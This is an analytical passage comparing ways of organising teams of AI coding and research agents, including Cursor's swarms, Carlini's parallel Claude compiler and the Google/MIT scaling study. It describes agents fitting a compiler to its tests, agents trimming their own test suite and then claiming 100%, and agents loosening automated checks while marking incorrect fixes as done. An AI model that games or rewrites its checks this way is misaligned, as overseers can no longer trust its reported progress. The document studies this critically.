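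Cursor's other large experiment was closer to the payment project, because it changed a program that people already used. Agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from Solid to React, two toolkits for building web interfaces, and made about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin wrote that it still needed careful review and didn't say whether Cursor would adopt it. The January post also describes a change that Cursor did accept, which made video rendering 25 times faster. Lin credits this change to "a long-running agent", apparently working alone.

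### What the sequence of designs can show

Lin never ran two of these early designs on the same project with the same model and instructions. Cursor switched from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, because the newer models followed instructions more precisely. Lin also kept rewriting the instructions. Asking for "20-100 tasks" instead of "many tasks", for example, made the agents much more ambitious. Lin concludes that the instructions matter more than the model or the software around it. If so, some of the improvement may have come from better instructions rather than from dividing the agents into planners and workers.

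It isn't entirely clear which design Cursor used to build the browser. In January, Lin described planners, sub-planners and workers, with a judge at the end of each cycle, but according to the February account, Cursor had removed the judge before adding sub-planners.

The early failures are more convincing than the later success. Waiting for a forgotten lock is an obvious problem whichever model is running. But good instructions might have led equal agents to take on hard tasks, and nothing in the posts rules that out.

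In spring 2026, Cursor tested its system with the chipmaker Nvidia on a different kind of work, speeding up 235 GPU kernels over three weeks (Lin, Modi and colleagues, *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*). Kernels are small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. A planner moved workers between problems according to how well work on each was going. The multi-agent system's code ran 38% faster on average than code optimised by a single agent, and was faster on 149 of the 235 problems.

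The researchers don't report how much time or money the single agent had, so its comparison with the team may not be fair. The kernels are also separate problems, so the workers hardly had to coordinate. A month later, *WarpSpeed Just Beat Cursor* (2026) reported that another system had beaten the same baselines on 90% of the problems in one day.

### A rebuilt system

By July 2026, Cursor had redesigned the system. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes it as a task tree that grows with the project, adding planners and workers where a part turns out to be complicated. Lin thinks the tree's main advantage is in managing context rather than in speed, because a planner never fills its context with code and a worker can ignore the rest of the project.

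Cursor also replaced Git, the usual version control system, which records every change to a program and combines the work of different programmers. Git's locks suit a few people better than hundreds of agents. The browser team had peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour, and the new system can peak at about 1,000 a second. Since every change passes through it, it is also a good place to detect collisions. Lin lists five problems and what Cursor did about them:

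| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways | Planners make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decide the same question |
| Planners keep undoing each other's changes | Agents record decisions in shared documents, and another agent reconciles contradictions |
| Workers overwrite each other's changes or abandon their own | A neutral agent merges the changes |
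| Popular files grow until everyone collides in them | Workers flag the file, the system blocks new commits to it, and another agent splits it up |
| Agents are afraid to change central code | An agent may break it on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why |

The last remedy would suit the refund problem. An agent could change the central refund function so that it no longer accepts an amount. Any shop code that still issues partial refunds would then fail to compile, and the agents working on that code would find the explanation and adapt, without needing a meeting or a message.

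Reviewers also returned, but in a different form. Some saw everything a worker had done, others only the result or only the code, and some ran on different models. Lin found that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but reviewers with different blind spots worked well together. This fits the earlier calculation about shared mistakes. Lin suspects that the reviewers improved the work a lot, but he didn't test the system without them.

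### Rebuilding a database

To compare the old and new systems, Cursor had both write a version of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the original code or its tests. Cursor then tested each version on an existing collection of millions of queries and counted the correct answers. Both systems used the same models and had the same amount of time, which makes this the best-controlled of Cursor's experiments.

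The new system did better than the old one with all four combinations of models. After four hours it scored between 73% and 85%, while the old system scored between 11% and 77%. The new system eventually reached 100% with every combination. The old system also reached 100% with at least one, Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, but its database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new system's.

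The difference was largest with Grok 4.5 in both roles. The old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours and had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file, before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and scored 80%. It made only about 1,000 commits in the first two hours, so it hardly needed a version control system that can handle about 1,000 per second, and the better coordination probably mattered more.

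In January, Lin had reported that hundreds of workers on the browser had "minimal conflicts". A browser has many parts that agents can build separately, and a database may have fewer. The two projects also used different models. A design that leads to few conflicts on one project can evidently fail badly on another.

The test has other limits. Cursor chose a task on which the old system had already struggled, and reports only one run for each combination. It had also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model went into "runaway spirals", so Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead. The claim that the new system always finished therefore excludes the model that gave the most trouble. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, an outside commentary, points out that few real projects have such a thorough test suite. They also seldom have 835 pages of correct documentation. Cursor also changed so many things at once that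 nobody can tell which of them helped.

### Strong planners and cheap workers

The July post also examines whether every agent needs an expensive model. The four combinations cost very different amounts:

| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

Lin argues that a project needs a frontier model only at a few points, mainly to divide the work at the start and to make the important design decisions. After that, a cheaper model can follow instructions. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. They cost $9,373 with GPT-5.5 and $411 with Composer under an Opus planner.

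Token use also seems to account for much of that gap, though The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to the models' prices. By its figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, of which the workers must have used at least 10 billion. The whole run with Opus and Composer used 2.6 billion. GPT-5.5's workers therefore used at least about four times as many tokens as that entire run, and each token cost more.

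The choice of planner also affects how much the workers cost. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus as a planner, but its Composer workers cost over $1,300, more than three times as much as Composer workers under Opus. A good plan may save more money than a cheap worker, although with one run of each, the difference could be luck. Composer and Grok are Cursor's own models, so the company has a commercial interest in concluding that they are good enough.

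Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which cost $5,153 and $20,057 respectively. This seems to mean that one model served as both planner and worker in each run, since Lin calls the Opus code the swarm's output. If so, the test included no single agent and can't show whether a team was worth using. Cursor graded these two runs only informally and published only the Opus run's code.

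### Bringing people back

Cursor's products give people more control than its experiments did. Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents*, from February 2026, describes agents that propose a plan and wait before carrying it out. Lindh's *Introducing Projects* presents a product from September in which a user talks to one coordinator. The coordinator writes no code and can direct thousands of other agents. The shop's owner could now choose a refund policy while the agents worked.

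Cursor says that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many sets of changes into their programs, and that new users merge 30% more. Heavy users may well have been more productive to begin with. The number of changes is also a doubtful measure of progress, as the 68,000 commits in the database test showed.

In November, Cursor let several people share a project, each with their own coordinator. According to Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, the coordinators talk to each other when their work overlaps. If one person's feature reads from a database that a colleague is changing, their coordinators agree on who goes first. The agents also share a task board that shows who is doing what, much like the file that Cursor's experiments began with. Equal agents are negotiating again, but there are only a few of them, and each has a person who can step in if they don't agree.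 Khandelwal doesn't report how often people step in.

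## Anthropic's C compiler: parallel agents without a manager

Around the time that Cursor replaced its equal agents with planners and workers, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, got equal agents to finish a large program. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C that can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. No agent planned the project, handed out tasks or collected the results.

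This is the main counter-example to the view that agents need a hierarchy to finish a large project. But each agent could run tests to see whether its work was right, without having to convince the others, and few projects offer that advantage.

### How an agent claimed a task

Carlini gave each agent its own copy of the code in an isolated environment. The shared version was in a central Git repository. Every session followed roughly the same steps:

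1. The agent reads the project's notes and chooses what to do, usually what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.
2. It claims the task by adding a small text file to a folder called `current_tasks`, for example `parse_if_statement.txt`.
3. It does the work.
4. It fetches the other agents' latest changes, merges them with its own, sends the result to the central repository and deletes its claim.
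5. A new session starts in a fresh environment, with no memory of the last one.

Git stopped two agents from claiming the same task. It rejects changes from anyone whose copy is out of date, so if two agents claim a task at the same moment, only the first claim goes through. The second agent has to fetch the latest version, where it finds the first agent's claim file and picks a different task. No agent has to wait for another, whereas Cursor's agents had queued for one lock on a shared file. If an agent crashed and left its claim behind, that would block only the task it had claimed.

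The method works only if both agents give the task the same name. If one claimed `parse_if_statement` and another `fix_conditionals`, both claims would succeed, and the agents would discover the overlap when they merged their changes. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

The agents couldn't send each other messages. They learned about one another's work from the code, the claims and the notes, which often listed approaches that had failed. The project was therefore neither a fixed workflow nor the free negotiation that OneManCompany criticises. It had no guarantee of termination either, because the program that started new sessions ran in an endless loop. (One agent did end its own loop, by accidentally shutting down the program that ran it.)

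Carlini also gave some agents standing jobs, but no authority over the other agents. One merged duplicate code, and others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of its output, the design of the code and the documentation.

### What the agents built

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust code without internet access. Their compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processors, as well as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed about 99% of the tests in most of the compiler test suites Carlini tried.

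The compiler also had gaps. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took up over 60 kilobytes, so it handed this part to GCC, the standard free compiler. The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs their compiler produced also ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes often broke something else.

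The result depended on the model as well as the organisation. Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a working compiler that could pass large test suites, but Opus 4.6 was the first whose compiler could also compile large real programs.

The agents kept working on the compiler after the post appeared. It now has its own assembler and linker and has built over 150 more projects, according to Anthropic's project page, *Claude's C Compiler*.

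### Where parallel work stalled

At first, the project was easy to divide. Hundreds of small tests failed for different reasons, and each agent picked one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to compile it.

The Linux kernel was different because it is one huge program. Every agent tried to compile it, hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. An orchestrator could have prevented the collisions by assigning the bug to one agent, but the other 15 would still have had nothing to do until that agent finished.

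Carlini split the problem by using GCC for comparison. A compiler translates a C program's files one at a time, so two compilers can share the work. Carlini's test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were not causing the failure. If it failed, the test program could switch some of them back to GCC and try again.

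Suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler miscompiles 20 of them. If it compiles all 1,000, every agent sees the same crash. If each agent instead tests the compiler on a different random 100 files, each set will contain two miscompiled files on average, and most of these will differ from the other agents'. An agent with one miscompiled file among its 100 can find it in about seven tests by halving the selection each time. The agents can then fix different bugs at the same time.

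Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together. These are hard to find at random, since a given pair would appear together in only about 1% of selections of 100 files. To find them, Carlini used delta debugging, which keeps removing parts of a failing case until only the parts that cause the failure remain.

### Tests in place of a manager

In Carlini's project, each failing test defined a piece of work, the claim files determined which agent did it, and the same tests showed whether it was done. Two agents might have had different ideas about how to translate a line of C, but the tests could show whether the translated program gave the expected output.

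This left Carlini with much of a manager's work. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and how they reported results. The tests had to print only a few lines, because long output fills an agent's context. The agents also couldn't tell how much time had passed and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could detect when it had broken something. Samples differed between agents, so sixteen samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests.

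Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every change. Cursor had instead allowed small errors, because a strict rule kept halting hundreds of agents. Strict checks probably delay work much less with only 16 agents.

The agents also shared a plan, although nobody had written one for them. Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, examined the project's history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He found that the first major change already contained the basic architecture, and that the design closely follows textbooks and existing compilers. Later agents therefore joined a project whose main parts were in place, and they knew from their training how such parts usually fit together. Sixteen agents building something less familiar would have more design decisions to make.

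It also mattered that the tests covered the merged program. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests for changes to the same code. In 85 pairs of requests, the obvious solutions clashed, though a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. In another 70, the two changes had to fit together. For example, one agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary. Git would merge the two changes without reporting a conflict, and the program would fail. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

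| Arrangement | Clashing requests | Requests that must fit together |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98% | 100% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

The parallel agents generally passed the tests for their own requests, so testing each agent's part separately would not have caught the problem. Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them exchange messages helped only a little, much as in the earlier experiments with pairs of programmers. The second row shows how much tests of the combined result can help a single agent. Such tests might help two agents less, because an agent that sees a test fail may still not know what its partner intends to change.

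None of this shows that Carlini's agents did better without a manager than they would have with one. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, also had agents write a C compiler in Rust, but with managers that divided the work, sometimes through five levels, and reviewed every result. The run took 123 hours and 1,019 agent sessions, and the compiler had 219,676 lines of Rust. The whole run cost $44.38 because the model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was very cheap.

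That compiler passed all 220 tests in one standard collection and 32 of 36 in another, and it could build SQLite. The researchers did not test it on the Linux kernel, so its low cost does not make it the better result. Both projects had a large set of outside tests. Huang and colleagues plan to compare flat and hierarchical teams on the same task.

### What the tests leave out

Carlini warns that the tests must be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. Lattner thinks this happened to some extent. Several choices in the compiler's design seemed meant to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general, and Lattner expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those it was tested on. Reports in the project's bug tracker seemed to confirm this.

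The project's page lists one gap that ordinary tests could easily miss. C programmers can mark a variable as atomic so that parts of a program using it at the same time do not interfere with each other's changes. The agents' compiler accepts the mark but ignores it. Most programs will still give the right answer nearly every time, but a few will occasionally corrupt their data. In the only paragraph on the page written by a person, the writer advises against using the compiler because nobody has validated its correctness.

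A test also stops being an outside test if the agents can change it. Huang and colleagues had a second team of DeepSeek agents continue work on an existing compiler. The agents' collection of test programs shrank from 1,870 to 1,820, partly because they excluded tests of features the compiler did not support. They finished with a score of 100%, which means less because they had helped choose the tests. Some of their changes were justified, since 190 of the 275 failures in an early run came from a fault in how the testing software compared results.

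*Instant Software Factories* (Jiang and Lysenko, 2026) reports the same problem in a working business, where about 30 agents maintained a program for installing security patches. The agents started at set times and had no orchestrator. They coordinated through the lists of problems and proposed changes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Over 15 days, the agents wrote 40 of the 58 changes to the project's automatic checks, and seven of those 40 loosened the checks.

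At least 25 of the 450 problems that the agents marked as fixed, or 5.6%, had incorrect fixes. Jiang and Lysenko did not test whether the looser checks caused these errors. People had to approve the changes, but one reviewer approved 502 of them without requesting any corrections. Jiang and Lysenko recommend measuring progress with tests that the agents cannot edit.

A project still needs a plan, even when the agents have an excellent test to work against. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to prove that xv6, a small operating system for teaching, works as intended. A proof checker examined all 1.6 million lines, so the researchers did not have to read the proofs. But they still had to lay out the overall plan in detail and help design the intermediate steps. Their instructions to the agents were about three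 times as long as their paper.

### Whether the payment project has such a test

An agent can test part of the web shop's project by making a purchase in the trial system that most payment providers offer and checking whether it goes through. The old provider still works, so it can serve as a reference, as GCC did for the compiler. An agent could put the same orders through both providers and compare what each customer is charged. If the totals differ, something is wrong with the new code or the new provider.

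This comparison would reveal the refund problem. A customer who returns a £20 shirt from a £60 order should get £20 back, but the new provider can only refund the full £60. Refunding £60 and then charging £40 gives the right total, so it would pass the test. Store credit would fail, because no money goes back to the customer. Agents working from the test would therefore choose the second charge, although the owner had not chosen it. They might also never ask customers for consent, because the test checks only totals.

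Whoever writes the test would in effect choose the refund policy, so the owner has to decide on it first. A developer can then turn that decision into further tests, such as one that checks whether the checkout page asks for consent to a second charge. After that, agents could claim failing tests, as Carlini's did, but they would save little time because most of the shop's tasks can't start until others are finished.

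### The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, a much larger group of about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved a problem that was harder to divide. They proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Under these equations, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

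OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes part of how the agents were organised. The company divided them into groups, and agents could communicate only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that the equations always behave well, while others tried to prove that they can break down. People made the large decisions. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others, including the group that found the proof.

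The agents took 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly 48,000 per message, so they probably did most of their work separately. OpenAI does not say how agents within a group divided the work or whether some managed others, so it is unclear whether this is a second case of agents succeeding without a manager.

The role of an outside test is also unclear. After the agents found the proof, GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into a form the proof checker Lean could verify. OpenAI does not say whether the agents used Lean during the search. If they didn't, they had to judge for themselves which partial results to trust.

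## Google and MIT's comparison of five ways to organise agents

Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser show what particular organisations of agents can build, but neither project compared its agents with a single agent using the same model and budget. Researchers from Google and MIT made such comparisons on several kinds of task. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises the first version of the study, which covered 180 combinations of model, design and set of tasks. The researchers have since extended it to 260.

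The results depended heavily on the task. A team with an orchestrator succeeded 80.8% more often than a single agent at financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at a crafting game.

### The designs and the tasks

The study compares one single-agent design with four kinds of team. A turn is one step in which an agent reasons and responds.

| Design | How it works | Average turns per task |
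|---|---|---|
| Single agent | one agent does everything, in at most 10 steps | 7.2 |
| Independent | three agents work without contact, and the system combines their results | 11.4 |
| Centralised | an orchestrator gives work to three workers and collects the results, for up to five rounds | 27.7 |
| Decentralised | three agents discuss the task with one another for three rounds | 26.1 |
| Hybrid | an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also exchange a few messages | 44.3 |

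Kim and Liu describe the independent agents as working on separate sub-tasks, but the full paper compares them to an ensemble, in which several agents usually attempt the same question. The difference matters because agents can outvote a mistaken one only if they answer the same question.

The first four sets of tasks were financial questions, web searches, office work such as managing emails and calendars, and crafting in the game Minecraft. The researchers ran each of the five designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made 180 combinations of task set, model and design. They later added 80 more by running the designs with eight of the models on two sets of software tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair reported faults in real programs, and in Terminal-Bench, they do jobs on a computer's command line.

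All the designs used the same tools and, according to the researchers, the same total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per task. With an equal budget, a team that takes more turns has fewer tokens for each. A single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn, a centralised team 170 and a hybrid team 110.

However, other figures in the paper don't fit an equal budget. Three centralised workers with three steps in each of five rounds could take 45 steps, compared with the single agent's 10. Single agents and centralised teams both succeeded on about 46% of the first four sets of tasks, but single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, part of their gain in finance may come from doing more work, and they did worse on other tasks despite that extra work.

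### Results by task

The table shows a single agent's success rate and how much that rate changed with three kinds of team. The changes are relative, so +81% in finance means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. The figures for the two software sets are averages of the eight models' published scores.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
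| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Crafting | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |
| Software repair | 48.8% | −13% | −3% | −6% |
| Command line | 31.3% | +6% | −20% | −6% |

The financial questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes each. Kahn (2025), in *Google researchers unlock some truths about getting AI agents to actually work*, explains that agents had to find information in US company filings and, for example, compare a firm's results with its managers' earlier forecasts. This work is easy to divide because one agent can study revenue, another costs and a third competitors, and none of them needs the others' results until the end. Even agents that didn't communicate with each other did much better than a single agent.

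Crafting is different because every action changes what is left for the next one. Suppose an agent has five planks and has to make a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. A single agent can turn two planks into four sticks and use the other three planks for the pickaxe.

An orchestrator might give the sticks to one worker and the pickaxe to another, and ask a third to look up the recipe, which either of the others could have done in one step. The pickaxe worker can't finish until the sticks are ready, so the division saves no time. If the stick worker makes extra sticks, eight in all, it uses four planks, leaving too few for the pickaxe. Dividing the job this way adds messages and a new way to fail, and makes no part of the job easier.

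Kim and Liu attribute the losses in crafting to communication, which they say left the agents too little of their budget for reasoning. That explanation is weaker if the teams used more tokens than the single agents. The agents also depended on one shared, changing set of materials, which would be a problem however large their budget. The hybrid team, with both an orchestrator and messages between workers, had the smallest loss, 39%.

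Single agents and centralised teams did about equally well on the software repairs, succeeding in 78 and 76 of 160 attempts. On the command-line tasks, single agents succeeded 50 times, centralised teams 40 and independent agents 53. The researchers used only 20 tasks from each software set because the test environments are expensive to run. The margin of error for one model with one design is typically about plus or minus 20 percentage points, so the true success rate behind a score of 50% could easily be 35% or 65%.

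Averages over different kinds of task largely hide the effect of how agents are organised. Over the first four sets, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralised teams 46.3% and decentralised teams 47.7%.

### Who should get the better model

On the web searches, the researchers also tried centralised teams that mixed a strong and a weak model from the same company. The table shows their success rates.

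| Models | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18% | 23% |

In all three pairs, teams did slightly better when the workers, rather than the orchestrator, had the stronger model. This seems to contradict Cursor's advice to combine strong planners with cheap workers, but each difference was between two and five questions out of 100, and the jobs differed. Cursor's planners made design decisions for a whole database, and its workers followed clear instructions. In a web search, the workers have to judge which sources to open and what to believe, while the orchestrator has little to design. Teams that used the strong model throughout did better than either mixture in every pair.

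### How large a team can be

The researchers fitted a formula to the average number of turns in each design:

```
turns  =  2.72 × (number of agents + 0.5)^1.724
```

It gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, so the number of turns grows much faster than the number of agents. The researchers conclude that with a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents hit a "hard resource ceiling", because each agent has too little of it left for its own reasoning.

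This is a big conclusion to draw from designs with at most four agents. The researchers' smaller experiment with up to nine agents doesn't show such a ceiling. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's gains from extra agents in the centralised design began to shrink only after the fifth. Teams without a fixed budget can grow much larger, and Cursor spent more as it added agents.

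*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a higher figure for teams that build applications. The number of tokens per agent was lowest with about eight agents. That doesn't make eight agents the cheapest team, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an application needs 640,000 tokens of work, which the agents share equally, and each agent also spends 10,000 tokens on coordination for every member of the team:

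| Agents | Tokens per agent | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650,000 | 650,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 160,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 16 | 200,000 | 3,200,000 |

A team of eight agents uses the fewest tokens per agent, but almost twice as many in total as one agent would. In the real experiments, too, total use kept rising as the teams grew. A team of eight might still be worth the money if it finishes sooner or builds something better, but the number of tokens per agent doesn't measure speed or quality.

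Multiplying the turns by the average messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for the centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams, so the number of messages doesn't explain the differences between these designs. The hybrid team took at least 16 more turns than either of the other two to send about the same number of messages, and was no more successful on average.

### The 45% rule

The study's best-known advice is that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to correct, while coordinating the team still takes work.

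The figure comes from a formula for predicting success rates. In its first version, the researchers expressed each quantity as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. Two of the terms describe the direct effect of adding agents:

```
0.063 × a  −  0.408 × s × a   =   a × (0.063 − 0.408 × s)

a   number of agents (on a logarithmic scale)
s   success rate of a single agent
```

More agents help if the expression in brackets is positive, which requires *s* to be below 0.063 / 0.408, or about 0.154. The researchers convert this to a success rate of about 45%. But 0.154 is slightly above the average, and the average single agent scored 46.6%, so the threshold should be slightly above 46.6%. The 45% figure is therefore a rough guide for developers.

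The evidence for the rule is also weaker than the researchers suggest. The 260 results come from only six sets of tasks, and results on the same set tend to resemble one another. When the researchers allowed for this, the single agent's success rate still clearly predicted a system's score (p = 0.004; chance alone would produce so strong a pattern in about 4 of 1,000 cases). This mainly means that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for teams, though the researchers take it as confirmation of the 45% rule. The rule depends on the term that combines the single agent's success rate with the number of agents, and for that term p was 0.105, so chance alone would produce such a pattern about one time in ten.

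The researchers tested 16 pairings of a model with one of the two sets of software tasks, and the rule held in 15 of them. In all nine pairings where a single agent scored below 45%, at least one of the four kinds of team did better. In six of the seven pairings where it scored 45% or more, no team did better. The exception was GPT-5 on software repair, where a single agent scored 65% and the decentralised team scored 70%.

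Luck could explain some of the nine gains. With only 20 tasks, the best of four teams can easily beat a single agent by chance, and in three of the nine cases it solved just one more task. The results for strong single agents are more convincing, because picking the best of four gave the teams the same advantage there, and they still failed to win in six of seven cases.

Two experiments described earlier also fit the rule. In CooperBench, a single agent completed about half of the tasks, and pairs of agents did worse. On the much harder SWE-Milestone goals, delegation helped Codex slightly. A low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that a team will do better, though. Single agents averaged 31.3% on command-line tasks, and the centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams all did worse.

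Kahn presents the 45% rule as advice for tasks whose steps must be done in order. The researchers state it for tasks in general, but Kahn's narrower version is probably safer, because three agents might still do better than one on a financial analysis that a single agent gets right half the time.

Kim and Liu expect smarter models to increase the need for teams of agents. The 45% rule suggests the opposite for any given task, since a better model is more likely to manage it alone. Kim and Liu could still be right if people give better models much harder work.

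### What the error factor of 17.2 means

People misunderstand the study's error amplification figures more often than any of its others. Kim and Liu define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result, and write that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", compared with 4.4 for centralised ones. In *Why Your Multi-Agent AI System Is Probably Making Things Worse?*, Chen draws the natural conclusion that if a single agent is wrong 5% of the time, independent agents could be wrong 86% of the time.

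A team can't be wrong 17.2 times as often as a single agent, because if a single agent were wrong 10% of the time, the team would be wrong 172% of the time. In the study, single agents failed on 53.4% of the first four sets of tasks and independent agents on 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed on 53.7%, almost the same as single agents.

In the latest version of the paper, the researchers explain that they estimated the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 by analysing the text of the agents' runs. They distinguish these factors from a separate measure of failed tasks. An agent can make many mistakes and still reach the right answer, or fail because of a single mistake. The researchers used one factor per design for all six sets of tasks, so the factors can't show whether errors spread more in crafting than in finance.

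The study also counts factual errors, and on this measure the effects are much milder. Independent agents made 4.6% more factual errors than single agents. Teams whose members checked one another's work, through an orchestrator or in discussion, made 22.7% fewer on average, and 31.4% fewer in finance, where numbers are relatively easy to check. On this measure, a centralised team reduces errors, although its "amplification" of 4.4 seems to mean the opposite.

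The orchestrator helped most with forgotten information. Agents overlooked facts established earlier at a rate of 24.1% when they worked independently and 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their results. This agrees with the earlier calculation that even an imperfect reviewer can remove many mistakes. But adding messages between workers caused more misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what. These occurred at a rate of 12.4% in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams and 3.2% in decentralised ones.

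### Predicting the best design

The researchers hope developers will use their formula to choose a design without testing all five. The formula combines 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and measurements of how the agents coordinated.

Across all six sets of tasks, the formula explains 37.3% of the variation in success rates, compared with 51.3% for the first version, which covered four sets. (At 100% it would predict every result exactly, and at 0% it would do no better than always guessing the average.) Measuring the models' ability by their average score as single agents raises the 37.3% to 41.3%, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

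The formula did better at ranking the designs. When the researchers withheld some of the results and had the formula predict the best design for those cases, it was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The withheld cases were new combinations from sets of tasks already used to fit the formula, although Kim and Liu call them "unseen tasks". A developer with a new kind of project can't expect the same accuracy, and the researchers admit that the formula predicts success rates poorly on a set it was not fitted to.

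They also tried three newer models on the web searches, with these success rates:

| Model | Single | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The formula's predictions were respectable, off by 7.7 percentage points on average. But it predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, and the hybrid was best for none of them. The researchers say the formula underestimates how much the hybrid's extra turns reduce performance with strong models.

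The broader patterns held up better. For every model, the best choice was a team with an orchestrator or a discussion, and the two models with the weaker single agents gained the most. But independent agents did slightly better than single agents with both Gemini models, after doing much worse with the older models. All three models date from late 2025 and better ones are now available, so these results may already be out of date too.

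The researchers also propose a simpler guide. They score each set of tasks for complexity from 0 to 1 and conclude that teams help when the score is below about 0.40. However, teams helped most on financial analysis, which scores 0.407, and did worst on crafting, which scores 0.419. These scores are almost the same, and both are above the threshold. The score also depends partly on how badly teams did on the tasks, so it can't independently predict their performance. The researchers acknowledge that it matters more whether the work divides into parts that agents can do separately, but they don't offer a way to measure this before a project starts.

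A developer would have to judge each case separately. The web shop's payment project resembles the financial analysis at first, because one worker can build the checkout page while another writes the refund function. If the second worker then discovers that the provider can't make partial refunds, the checkout page has to change too, and the project becomes more like crafting. The 45% rule doesn't help either, because the shop is changing its provider only once and so has no success rate.

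### Designs the study did not test

None of the five designs is a deep task tree. The centralised team has one orchestrator and one level of workers, who can't divide their tasks further or lead teams of their own. Cursor's sub-planners and OneManCompany's subtasks allow both. A team of three workers answering a financial question that takes half an hour doesn't need a second level of management, so the study couldn't have shown its benefits.

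The decentralised design isn't free negotiation either, because the agents stop after three rounds whether or not they agree. The study therefore measures how well a short discussion works, but not how often agents without a round limit would agree on a plan or how long they would take.

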